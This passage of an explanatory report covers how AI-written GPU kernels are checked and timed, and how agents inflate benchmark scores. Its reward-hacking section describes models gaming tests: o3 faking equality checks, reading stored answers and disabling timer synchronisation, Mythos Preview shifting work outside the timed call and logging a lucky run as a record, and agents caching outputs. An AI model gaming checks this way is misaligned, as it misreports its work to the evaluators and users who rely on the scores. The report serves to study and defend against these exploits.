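No single tolerance can accept correct low-precision kernels and still reject wrong ones, because the size of a legitimate rounding error depends on the input. Shi tested the backward pass of RMSNorm, a step that divides each row by its root mean square. On ordinary random inputs, correct bfloat16 versions needed absolute and relative tolerances (atol and rtol) of 0.00625. On rows where the root mean square was close to zero, the division magnified the rounding errors, and correct versions needed tolerances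 of 0.125, 20 times as large.

The reference can also be less accurate than the code being tested. In one case, the exact gradient was about 0.001465. A kernel from the Liger library matched it to four digits, but PyTorch's bfloat16 code gave 0.001816, which is 24% too high. A checker that uses the PyTorch result as its reference rejects the more accurate answer. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct Liger runs in Shi's tests.

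Engineers often respond by loosening the check. One test in vLLM, a library for running language models, allowed errors of up to 0.5 and missed a bug that corrupted outputs. A Liger test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Shi tried 400 combinations of tolerances. None that kept false rejections to 1% or less in each group of inputs caught more than 31 of 53 planted faults.

Evaluators can instead set the tolerance for each task. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets it at 1.5 times the error that correct kernels rarely exceed. This raised the share of faulty runs caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the old tolerances rejected none. Lin and colleagues also set tolerances for each task, by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin.

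A formula can do this without trial runs. In HPCAgent-Bench, Budanaz and colleagues let the absolute tolerance grow with the length of the sum:

tolerance = the larger of atol and (ε × √ℓ × largest |reference output|)

Here ε is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format used for the sum, and ℓ is the number of terms. For 8,192 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the second part is about 0.001% of the largest output. The 16-bit formats use a different formula. In a test that corrupted correct 64-bit outputs in 17 ways, the check accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs on one group of tasks and 7.0% on another.

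Shi's method is more precise. It follows rounding errors through the computation and calculates a separate error limit for each output. It caught 50 of the 53 faults, with no false alarms in the main tests. However, someone must first list where a correct kernel may round and to what format. If an agent finds a legitimate way to use lower precision that is not on the list, its kernel does not count as correct.

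Whether lower precision counts as a fair speedup therefore depends partly on the rules. Lin and colleagues allow it if the inputs and outputs keep their formats and the results meet tight tolerances. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes an agent's run on SOL-ExecBench, adds a robustness test with 16 random seeds.

Harsher test inputs can also make the checker reject correct kernels, because rounding errors can exceed the tolerance when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that draws inputs of widely varying size, it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

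### Proofs instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover every input. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had language models write proofs that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch reference. The proof checker Lean verifies each step, so a mistake by the model causes the proof to fail instead of producing a false guarantee. People still have to check the description of the GPU and its operations, but only once for each programming language.

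In one example, a matrix multiplication kernel was missing one instruction that makes threads wait for one another. It could still pass every test on a GPU where the threads happened to run in a safe order. The failed proof showed which threads could collide. The system verified nine of ten kernels from widely used software and found a previously unknown bug of this kind in the tenth.

However, the proofs assume exact arithmetic. A kernel that adds thousands of numbers in 16 bits could be proved equivalent to its reference but give inaccurate results, so the harness still needs a tolerance for rounding errors.

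## How is a speedup timed, and how much of it can be noise?

Once a kernel passes the correctness check, its score depends on its measured running time and the baseline's, and both usually vary from run to run. Careless timing can be wrong by a factor of two or three, and even careful timing can be off by a percent or more. An agent that keeps the fastest of hundreds of timings will tend to pick one with an error in its favour.

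### Inside the timed loop

Lin and colleagues use a fairly strict timing procedure in SOL-ExecBench. In each trial, the harness runs the kernel 10 times without recording anything and then times 50 runs. It reports the mean of three trials.

The 10 warm-up runs let one-time startup work finish before timing begins. *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch* (Atkins and MacLeod, 2023) lists examples such as loading the kernel, reserving memory and trying out convolution methods to find the fastest. This work adds little to the running time of a program that runs the kernel thousands of times, but it could take up most of a short test.

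The harness must also wait for the GPU. PyTorch puts a kernel in a queue and moves on to the next line of Python while the GPU works. A timer that stops at that point measures only the launch, so a slow kernel looks as quick as a fast one. The program can wait for the GPU before it stops the timer, but the result then includes the time taken to wake the program. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, found that this took about 130 microseconds. The delay made some timings of one version four times too long, although the kernel's own running time was steady. SOL-ExecBench avoids most of this overhead with CUDA events, time stamps that the GPU records before and after the kernel.

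Before every timed run, the SOL-ExecBench harness clears the GPU's cache by writing zeros to 256 megabytes of memory, and it copies the inputs to new addresses. Otherwise, a run could read data that the previous run left in the cache, which is faster than reading it from main memory. In a real network, other steps usually run between two uses of the same kernel and overwrite that data. But when a kernel normally reads what the previous kernel has just written, clearing the cache can make it look slower than it would be in practice.

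### Clock speed

A GPU changes its clock speed depending on its temperature and power use. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) puts the typical variation at 5 to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. In one session, *What Irregularity Costs* recorded a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If a harness times the baseline first and the new code afterwards, a rise like this looks like a speedup.

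SOL-ExecBench locks the clock of its B200 GPUs at 1,500 MHz. *CompoundingKernel*, a paper from Amazon, ran its own B200s at up to 1,965 MHz but compared the results with the benchmark's published baseline times. Its 235 kernels averaged a 5.30× speedup this way, compared with 4.47× when it used the official site's timings where available. The faster clock inflated the average speedup by about 19%.

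A badly written timing loop can also hide a real speedup. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own loop, which paused between trials. The GPU lowered its clock speed while idle, which made the kernel seem slow, and they withdrew a real result. They then switched to KernelBench's timing function, with a cold cache, 5 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, and they discard the first timed run. They also time plain PyTorch and torch.compile in the same process as the new kernel.

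Locking the clock makes timings comparable, but they may not match normal use. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that kernels ran 1.82 to 1.84 times slower under an NVIDIA profiler's default lock than at the GPU's normal clock speed. The lock slows the arithmetic units but not the main memory, so it can also change which of two kernels is faster.

Evaluators who cannot lock the GPU's clock speed can alternate between the baseline and the new code, so that a slow drift affects both about equally. This does not help with noise that changes from one run to the next. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) timed old and new code in 1,354 pairs on a shared AI accelerator. The errors of the two timings had a correlation of almost exactly zero, so pairing cancelled almost none of the noise.

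### Other programs on the same GPU

SOL-ExecBench times only one kernel at a time on each GPU. It also runs each submission in its own process, so one submission cannot leave anything behind that affects the next.

*KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that kernels appeared to take 1.5 to 3.2 times as long when eight tests shared a GPU as when they ran alone. Sharing can also reverse a ranking. One agent's best kernel took 49.0 microseconds and the next fastest took 50.3. When 64 agents shared the hardware, the same kernels were timed at 53.9 and 49.3, so an agent relying on those timings would have kept the slower one.

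Reserving a GPU for the whole of each test is wasteful, because most of that time goes to start-up, compilation and checking. In a typical test that Feng and colleagues examined, the timed loop took 0.22 of 2.6 seconds. Their system pauses other programs only during that loop, which allowed 3.4 times as many tests per hour on NVIDIA GPUs while keeping the timings close to those of a kernel running alone. More tests per hour let an agent try more ideas. The Amazon team moved compilation out of the reserved period, which, together with other changes, let it test 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

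### Mean, median or minimum?

Even with these precautions, some runs are unusually slow. In *KernelBrain* (2026), the 99th percentile of a kernel's timings was about 1% above the median for a large softmax but 25% above it for a small RMSNorm task.

A few slow runs raise the mean but usually have little effect on the median. If 95 of 100 runs take 10 microseconds and five take 12.5, the mean is 10.125 microseconds and the median is 10. KernelBench and SOL-ExecBench both report means, so such runs can shift their scores slightly.

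The median of repeated timings is usually a safer choice than the minimum. Some engineers prefer the minimum because interference from other programs can only add time, but a brief rise in the clock speed can make a run unusually fast. The minimum can also only fall with more runs, so a harness that times the new code more often than the baseline would favour the new code.

### Tasks that are too short

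Dozens of KernelBench's original Level 1 and 2 tasks took only microseconds on an H100. For tasks this short, much of the measured time can be launch overhead, the time the CPU takes to start a kernel. Atkins and MacLeod explain that this overhead can be included even when timing with CUDA events, which record time stamps on the GPU. If the GPU finishes its work before the CPU sends the next command, it sits idle between the two time stamps, and the measurement includes that idle time.

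Suppose a task takes 13 microseconds, of which 5 are launch overhead. A new kernel that does the remaining work in half the time takes 9 microseconds in total, so it scores 1.44× instead of 2×. If the task took 7 milliseconds with the same overhead, the score would be almost exactly 2×.

For version 0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence therefore resized the tasks in these two levels, aiming for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100:

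| Task | Original time | Time in v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms |
| Sum reduction | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms |
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms |

Evaluators who need to keep a task small can record many runs as a CUDA graph, which the CPU launches with a single command. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, has a timing function that does this and switches between copies of the inputs so that the data for each run isn't already in the cache.

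Launch overhead slows programs made of many tiny kernels, and fusion reduces it by cutting the number of launches. The larger KernelBench tasks measure kernel quality better, but reducing launch overhead barely changes the speedup measured on them.

Timings of short kernels are also noisier. On NVIDIA's H20, when Feng and colleagues repeated their timings with no other program on the GPU, one in twenty kernels that ran for less than 0.1 milliseconds was at least 12.1% slower than the first time. For kernels that ran for more than 1 millisecond, the figure was 0.9% on the H20 and 3.2% on AMD's MI308X.

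### Keeping the best of many timings

Random errors can make a kernel look faster or slower, but an agent that keeps only its fastest timing selects the errors that make it look faster. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an extreme case. At the end of a task in which a user had asked it to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. The median time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model logged one run of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST". In its own notes, it called this "same code, lucky measurement".

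The record time of 7.473 microseconds gives an apparent speedup of 1.4% over the normal 7.58 microseconds (7.58 / 7.473 = 1.014), although the code had not changed. Anthropic describes the record as about two standard deviations from normal, so one standard deviation is roughly 0.05 microseconds, or 0.7%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single timing has about a 2.3% chance of being that far below the mean, but the chance that at least one of 160 timings is that fast is about 97%.

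For normally distributed errors, the expected size of the false gain depends only on the noise and the number of timings:

| Timings of identical code | Expected distance of the fastest below the mean | False gain with 0.7% noise | False gain with 3% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 standard deviations | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 1.77 standard deviations | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 160 | 2.67 standard deviations | 1.9% | 8.0% |

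Timing noise alone would therefore be expected to produce a record of about 7.44 microseconds, faster than the one the model logged. This estimate is approximate, because not all 160 experiments were reruns and real timings tend to have a longer tail on the slow side. But the model's record gives no reason to think the code had become faster.

Usually an agent compares kernels that really do differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, but the statistics are the same if the true differences and the errors are both normally distributed:

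real share of the winner's measured lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here the lead is measured over the average candidate, s is the standard deviation of the true differences, and e is the standard deviation of the timing errors. If s is ten times e, 99% of the lead is real, but if s is half of e, only 20% is. Selection bias therefore hardly matters early in a search, when one kernel may be twice as fast as another, and matters most at the end, when an agent tries hundreds of small changes to code that is already good.

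### How small a gain can be trusted?

The remedy is to choose a kernel first, then time it and the baseline again, and report only the new timings. These are as likely to be too slow as too fast, so the bias disappears. In the Mythos Preview case, the new timings would have centred on 7.58 microseconds again. When Agarwal and colleagues re-timed their results, three claimed speedups failed. Re-timing does not help if the code tampers with the timed region, because the false result will repeat.

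Averaging many fresh runs reduces the remaining random error. If each version gets n independent runs, the standard error of the difference between the two means is:

standard error = e × √(2/n)

If noise is 0.7% and each version is run 50 times, the standard error of the measured speedup is about 0.14%, so even a gain of 0.3% would stand out. But runs in one session share the same machine and temperature, so their timings can all be off in the same direction. In *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark that includes ordinary server processors, repeated timings of the same code varied by only 0.2%, but measuring kernels again on new machines changed their speedups by a median of about 1%. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whole programs, scoring the same submissions twice gave results that differed by a median of about 3%.

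For a kernel that runs longer than a millisecond, a gain of about 3% is believable if it appears in fresh runs on a reserved GPU with a steady clock. To be believable, a gain below 1% should also appear on several machines. For kernels shorter than 0.1 milliseconds, even a 10% gain in a single re-timing can be luck, so the 1.4% gain in the Mythos Preview case would have meant little even without the 160 attempts.

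These limits are rough because noise varies between kernels. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* reports that reruns of the same program on a shared accelerator differed by a median of 0.5% for one kernel and 8.5% for another. An evaluator can measure the noise directly by timing the unchanged code against itself.

During the search, some agents replace their best kernel only if a new one is faster by a fixed margin. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used a 3% noise band. This avoids many false improvements but can also reject real ones, and ten separate gains of 2% would multiply to a 1.22× speedup. Re-timing promising candidates takes more GPU time but can keep such gains.

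An agent's search depends partly on luck, which better timing does not remove, so comparing two similar agents takes several runs of each. In *KernelShift*, three runs of the same agent gave overall speedups that varied by 4.5%.

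## How do agents get high scores without faster computation?

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, can multiply a score by a thousand, while lucky timings usually add a few percent. An agent can make missing or wrong output pass the correctness check, keep its work out of the measured time, or exploit a task that doesn't require the work. Kernel benchmarks have to let agents write and run code, which NIST, the US standards institute, argues makes the problem particularly acute for agents.

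### Getting past the check

Some kernels pass the check without modifying the harness. PyTorch's torch.empty function reserves memory without clearing it. If the harness has just run the reference code and released the memory that held its answer, new code that reserves a block of the same size may get that same block, with the correct answer still in it. Code that returns the block unchanged then passes the check in almost no time. In its early-2025 experiments, METR removed one result that was far too fast and that it believed had arisen this way. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists such empty kernels among the common exploits on KernelBench.

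The best-known case of a system evading a correctness check dates from February 2025. Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had found kernels as much as 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the evaluation. In a correction quoted in Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said that the system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to skip the correctness check, and that it could also exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, made its evaluation harness stricter and promised a revised paper.

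Lange and colleagues' follow-up paper shows kernels that passed KernelBench's own check with fake speedups of 50 to 120×. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Hari, Balaji and colleagues later had a language model review the fastest correct kernels in Sakana AI's public archive. The model accepted a kernel for 52 of 59 KernelBench tasks, and the accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13× over PyTorch.

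Other agents have interfered with the harness's answer check or timer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes code by OpenAI's model o3 that returned a special object instead of a normal list of numbers. Whenever the harness compared this object with the correct answer, PyTorch treated them as equal. In another task, which required a fast Triton kernel, o3's code searched the running program for the answer the harness had already computed and returned it. The code also disabled the command that makes the harness wait for the GPU, so the timer would have stopped early even if the kernel had done some work.

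### Hiding work from the clock

A GPU can work through several queues, called streams, at the same time. A timer that measures only one stream misses work on the others. METR excluded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably, though the agents may have used streams without trying to hide anything.

Lin and colleagues found a subtler case in SOL-ExecBench. One submission recorded its kernel as a CUDA graph for the harness to replay, but the kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the graph was empty. The kernel ran once during recording and filled the output with correct numbers, and the timed replays then did no work.

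Agents can also exploit a harness that runs the same kernel many times. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of Claude agents write a fused kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many small networks. Some early runs showed speedups above 1000×. The harness passed in the same input objects every time, and an agent had written code that stored the first output and returned it whenever those objects were passed in again. The correctness check still passed because the stored output was correct. With such caches banned, the final kernel was 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch reference code.

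In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had used a related exploit in a task to speed up code that trains a language model. The harness called one function outside the timed part. Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed call only had to look up the result. Anthropic had not seen this exploit in its earlier models, and it excluded the affected trials.

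Lin and colleagues counted the exploits that came up when their own agents worked on the SOL-ExecBench tasks. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task calls for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a stream that the timer misses | 100 | 2.5% |
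| Returning stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

### Tasks that don't require the work

One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices, takes the largest number in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies GELU. After the second step, each row contains only one number, which equals the row's mean. The subtraction therefore always gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. A kernel can skip the multiplication, write zeros and still be correct for every ordinary input. Hari and colleagues saw models do this often and dropped the task.

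Models can also ignore the purpose of a task while giving the right answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence has seen models call PyTorch's ready-made operations when they were supposed to write CUDA code. Other models wrote a CUDA kernel but never called it.

Hari and colleagues found kernels that did only part of the work and passed because the check was weak. Some skipped a step, such as adding a bias. Others computed the beginning of the output and filled the rest with zeros, or replaced a complicated function with a straight line that approximated it on the benchmark's inputs.

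### Mistake, shortcut or gaming?

A very high speedup can be legitimate. Luo and colleagues report a 1101× speedup for another of their kernels, which selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens of a text. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them are selected and scoring them is unnecessary, but the PyTorch reference scored them anyway. In 69 of the 128 test cases, no text was longer than that, and the kernel was hundreds or thousands of times as fast. Skipping the scoring is legitimate because a user with short texts would get the same benefit. The mixture-of-experts cache reached a similar speedup, but it wouldn't help a user, because real inputs keep changing.

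Whether the gain would persist in normal use is therefore a better test than its size, but the always-zero kernel would pass that test too. Hari and colleagues admit that it could be called a valid optimisation, but they excluded the task because it doesn't test what its designers intended. By contrast, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab presented kernels as a success when they skipped multiplications by zero in its diagonal-matrix task. Unlike a program that always outputs zero, multiplication by diagonal matrices is something people need.

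Evaluators disagree more about the rules than about the blatant cases:

- **Library code.** Hari and colleagues reject solutions built only from PyTorch operations, although they call them valid, because they want to measure custom kernel writing. METR let its agents use PyTorch, and Lin and colleagues required their agents to use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. With GPT-5-mini, allowing such solutions would have raised one of Hari and colleagues' results from 1.27× to 2.28×.
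- **Lower precision.** This is the most common exploit in Lin and colleagues' count, but they also allow lower precision if the result meets a tight tolerance. Hari and colleagues allow 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit tasks. Without the precision cases, Lin and colleagues' rate of reward hacking would fall from 14.5% to 8.1%.
- **Stored weights.** Some kernels keep a converted copy of a network's weights between runs. This works when the weights are fixed but gives wrong answers if training changes them in place. Hari and colleagues treat it as a minor issue and accept the kernel. Luo and colleagues require the agent to report the times with and without the stored data separately.

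It is harder to tell a mistake from deliberate gaming. The reused-memory result could have come from an agent that forgot to fill in its output. In the Triton task, however, there is strong evidence of gaming because the code was designed to behave differently under test. o3 wrote in its comments that the code would return the precomputed answer under the scorer and run a real kernel elsewhere.

METR also asked o3, after it had planned one exploit, whether the plan matched the user's intention. o3 answered no in all ten trials, but on some tasks it reliably answered yes. METR left one task, which banned certain PyTorch operations, out of its count because it could not tell whether models that used them were gaming the score or had forgotten the rule.

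A benchmark score must exclude false speedups whether or not the model intended them. Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do in other work. METR suspects that models learn to use exploits in training, where doing so can earn high scores.

### Do instructions help?

Hari and colleagues tested the easiest defence, which was to tell GPT-5-mini not to rely on library code and not to game the benchmark. Across four set-ups, attempts that used only library code fell from 536 to 95, but attempts flagged as gaming rose from 97 to 126.

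METR gave o3 a task to optimise training code and told it to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It ran each version 20 times, and most runs still began with a plan to cheat. When METR instead presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week project, found cheating in 10 of 10 runs of a training-optimisation task. Clearer instructions did not help there either, but a more situational instruction reduced cheating to 3 of 10 runs.

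Hiding the scoring code may help more. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on its AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring function. The research tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds, so visibility may not be the only reason. Luo and colleagues also blame full access to the project's code. Their instructions to every agent banned caches, but no person reviewed the final kernels, so their results depend on whether the harness caught any remaining exploits.

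### What each technical defence misses

Reward hacking can greatly inflate a benchmark's results if it isn't filtered out. Hari and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a compact language for describing kernels, called μCUTLASS, and up to 40 attempts at each of 59 tasks. Its geometric mean speedup was 5.34× before filtering and 2.85× after. Part of the reason is that agents build on their earlier attempts, so once one attempt contained an exploit, later ones tended to inherit it. A scaffold that keeps the fastest code will also keep the exploit.

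**Fresh inputs** stop the simplest caches. Lin and colleagues move the inputs by 256 bytes in memory before each timed run, so a cache keyed on their address no longer works. This would have defeated the mixture-of-experts cache. The moved copies hold the same numbers, though, so a cache keyed on the inputs' shape would still return the right output. Using new random values in the correctness trials catches some of these caches, but no input values can reveal a kernel that skips the work in the task whose correct output is always zero.

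**Isolated processes** keep one submission from affecting the next, but they don't protect the harness from the submission that is running. In SOL-ExecBench, the reference code runs separately, but the harness then sends its outputs to the process that runs the new kernel, where submitted code could still search for them. Lin and colleagues therefore add checks inside that process. The harness verifies that nobody has replaced the timing functions, counts the active threads, rejects any output that is not an ordinary PyTorch tensor, and makes the GPU finish all its work. These checks target known exploits, but one of them, a ban on multiple streams, also rules out some legitimate kernels.

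**Static checks** examine code or logs for suspicious patterns. One of Hari and colleagues' checks rejects an attempt if every kernel in the profiler's list comes from a known library. It works well against pure library code, but an agent could get past it by adding one trivial kernel of its own. Reading the source has limits too, since Lin and colleagues found submissions containing precompiled machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer cannot follow.

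**Review by a language model** can catch exploits nobody has listed in advance. Hari and colleagues' reviewer saw the kernel, the reference code and a description of the work the task should require. When GPT-5.2 wrote the kernels, the reviewer flagged between 104 and 139 attempts per set-up for returning a fixed or stored output, which weaker models rarely did. Together with the other automatic checks, it removed between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up, or up to about 13%. Another part of the paper lists 345 library-only attempts for a single set-up, so these counts are not fully consistent. They also don't show how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate kernels it rejected.

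Results from other benchmarks suggest that such reviewers catch many exploits that ordinary tests miss. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while extra hidden tests helped very little. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes a judge that takes the majority of several GPT-5 verdicts. On GSO, a benchmark for code optimisation, this judge classed 30% of solutions as reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were exploits that the correctness tests had not caught.

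Judges are less reliable on difficult technical questions. Lange and colleagues tuned three judges to spot faulty CUDA kernels, using sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 82% of the time about compilation errors and 80% about memory errors, but only 73% about numerical errors.

**Transcript review** looks at how the agent reached its result, including any plan it wrote down. METR tested two ways of detecting cheating on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the two methods found five cases. A language model that read what the agent had written caught four, and a simple search for unusually high scores caught three. Both methods also produced many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose runs for people to read. If a model doesn't describe its exploit, finding it can require careful reading by someone who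 knows the task.

METR also warns against punishing a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring code.

**Human review of top scores** is usually the last step. Anthropic had people check every trial that set a maximum score, and Lin and colleagues do the same for any kernel that could become a new baseline. This protects the headline result fairly well but provides little information about how often agents cheat. When METR read every run in three groups of tasks, not just the best ones, it found far more cheating, because many attempts to cheat had failed and scored badly. A false result with an ordinary score can also go unnoticed. The wrong softmax kernel, with a speedup of only 1.74×, misled Agarwal and colleagues for two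 days.

Careful review takes a lot of time. The developer of kernelbench.com, an independent benchmark, publishes every transcript, audits each run before listing it, and has disqualified several apparent wins. On Manifund, the developer requested $15,000 for six months, including $5,000 for personal time, most of which goes into these audits.

Evaluators can use the speed-of-light bound, an estimate of the shortest runtime the hardware allows, to catch exploits they don't already know about. Hari and colleagues reject any runtime more than 10% below the bound. They calculate the bound for 16-bit arithmetic because a 32-bit bound would flag legitimate kernels that use lower precision. The check catches code that does almost nothing, but it rarely flagged anything in their tests because most exploits were not fast enough to trigger it.

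A false speedup can be large and still pass the check. On the 59 tasks, a kernel at the bound would be 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch on average, while the best kernels that passed review reached 3.91 times. If PyTorch takes 7.46 milliseconds on a typical task, the bound is 1 millisecond and the best accepted kernel takes about 1.9. A kernel that skips part of the work and finishes in 1.2 milliseconds would set a new record without triggering the check, which only rejects times below 0.9 milliseconds.

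The check can also reject code that legitimately avoids work, as in the diagonal-matrix task. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the bound as a reason to examine both the kernel and the bound.

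## Faster than what? Results against plain PyTorch, production kernels and hardware limits

Even an honest speedup depends on what the evaluator compares the new code with. Suppose an agent's kernel runs in 1 millisecond. Four evaluators could report this result in four ways:

| Baseline | Running time of the baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 20 ms | 20× speedup |
| torch.compile | 6 ms | 6× speedup |
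| Kernel from an expert library | 0.9 ms | 0.9×, a slowdown |
| Speed-of-light bound | 0.6 ms | 60% of the limit |

All four reports are accurate. But without an agent, torch.compile would have given a 3.3× speedup over plain PyTorch, and the expert library would have given 22×. A perfect kernel would be 33 times as fast as plain PyTorch but only 1.5 times as fast as the library, so no agent could achieve a large speedup on this task with the library as the baseline.

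### Plain PyTorch and torch.compile

Many early benchmarks used plain PyTorch as the baseline, because each task already included PyTorch code that defined the correct answer. METR did the same in its February 2025 study. It took the first three levels of KernelBench, removed the tasks it had found to be flawed, and added 14 harder ones based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama and the video generator Hunyuan Video. Its KernelAgent scaffold ran many attempts in parallel and gave the models being tested documentation for Triton and CUDA.

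| Best kernel per task from | Average speedup over plain PyTorch |
|---|---|
| The models in the original KernelBench tests | 1.05× |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in KernelAgent | 1.81× |
| o3-mini in KernelAgent | 1.81× |
| All the models in KernelAgent | 2.01× |

OpenAI's o3-mini, then newly released, did as well alone as the three older models combined. Most of the gains were modest. When the best kernel from any model was used for each task, 93% of tasks ran more than 5% faster, but only 5.4% reached a 6.5× speedup, and the highest speedup was 30×.

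METR also calculated when this optimisation pays for itself. With o3-mini, the break-even point was an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100. Someone who planned to run a PyTorch model for longer than that would save money by having the agent optimise it first. The saving follows from the speedup s and the original running time T:

GPU-hours saved = T × (1 − 1/s)

A 1.81× speedup saves about 12 GPU-hours on a job that would otherwise take 27. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, that is worth about $30, which is consistent with METR's spending of up to $35 per task. If an engineer charged $3,000 for the same kernel, it would have to run for about a hundred times as long to break even. METR therefore saw a use for agents in projects that spend only hundreds of dollars on computing, too little to justify hiring a kernel engineer.

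However, the 27-hour figure applies only if the user would otherwise run plain PyTorch. If torch.compile had already made the program 1.4 times as fast, the agent's kernel would add only a further 1.29× speedup, and the break-even point would rise to about 53 hours.

METR's tasks were much easier than the work of kernel engineers at a leading AI company. Such a company starts from highly tuned CUDA code and spreads its models over many GPUs, while METR's agents started from simple PyTorch code on one GPU. METR estimated that its agents used about a hundred-thousandth of the resources a leading company spends on optimising each model architecture. Employees of several such companies told METR privately that its work did not come close to improving on theirs. METR had no human engineers attempt the tasks, so it could not say how good a 1.81× speedup was.

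METR notes that the 1.05× average speedup in the original KernelBench result was below what torch.compile achieves alone, so a user would have done better on average with torch.compile than with the models' kernels.

On KernelBench's Level 1, kernels from PyTorch's KernelAgent averaged 1.56 times the speed of torch.compile after the team added hardware measurements to the agent's feedback. That change made the kernels 2.02 times as fast as those from earlier versions. Dividing 1.56 by 2.02 suggests that the earlier kernels, though correct, ran at only about 0.77 times the speed of torch.compile. Level 1 may favour the agent, because its tasks are single operations and give torch.compile little to fuse.

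### Production kernels

Companies that serve AI models rarely run plain PyTorch. They use software such as vLLM and SGLang, whose developers have already replaced the slow parts with tuned kernels. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used those kernels as the baseline.

The team started from 47 model architectures, including language models, image generators and robot controllers, and divided each into its parts. This gave 384 tasks: 108 single operations (Level 1), 155 fused operations (Level 2), 74 layers or blocks (Level 3) and the 47 whole models (Level 4). The code for a layer calls the code for its parts, as in real software. Each task has nearly the same interface as the matching production module, so an engineer can copy a finished kernel into vLLM or SGLang with little extra work. The input shapes come from real runs. On the 11 models used to test agents, the team recorded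 12.4 million calls and reduced them to 582 test cases.

Oliaro and colleagues tested five agents on B200 GPUs for a total of 6,900 agent-hours. Two of them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are general coding agents. KDA and AKO are scaffolds behind winning entries in a 2026 kernel-writing contest, and Dr. Kernel is a model trained to write Triton. The table shows each agent's average speedup over production kernels, with each kernel tested separately and only correct kernels counted.

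| Agent | Level 1 (47 tasks) | Level 2 (64 tasks) | Level 3 (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× |
| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× |

Four of the agents beat the production kernels at every level and solved almost every task. This is a much stronger result than METR's, because experts had already tuned the baseline code.

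The team then combined each agent's winning kernels, so that its layers ran on its own lower-level kernels instead of the production ones. Of the 71 Level 3 kernels that had won separately, 26 now gave wrong results, including 13 of Codex's 18. Some of the others slowed down. For example, the speedup of Claude Code's version of the main part of YOLOv10, a model that detects objects in images, fell from 30.3× to 7.2×.

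The averages don't show this problem. Codex's Level 3 average rose from 2.92× to 5.79× in the combined test because only five kernels were left to average. When the agents rewrote the higher-level kernels on top of their finished lower-level ones, they produced 80 correct winners at Level 3 instead of 45.

### From one kernel to a whole model

In the last test, Oliaro and colleagues put the kernels into the 11 complete models and ran real requests. They tested two sets of kernels from each of five agents, one written separately and one written level by level, for a total of 110 trials. Only 22 ran correctly without changes.

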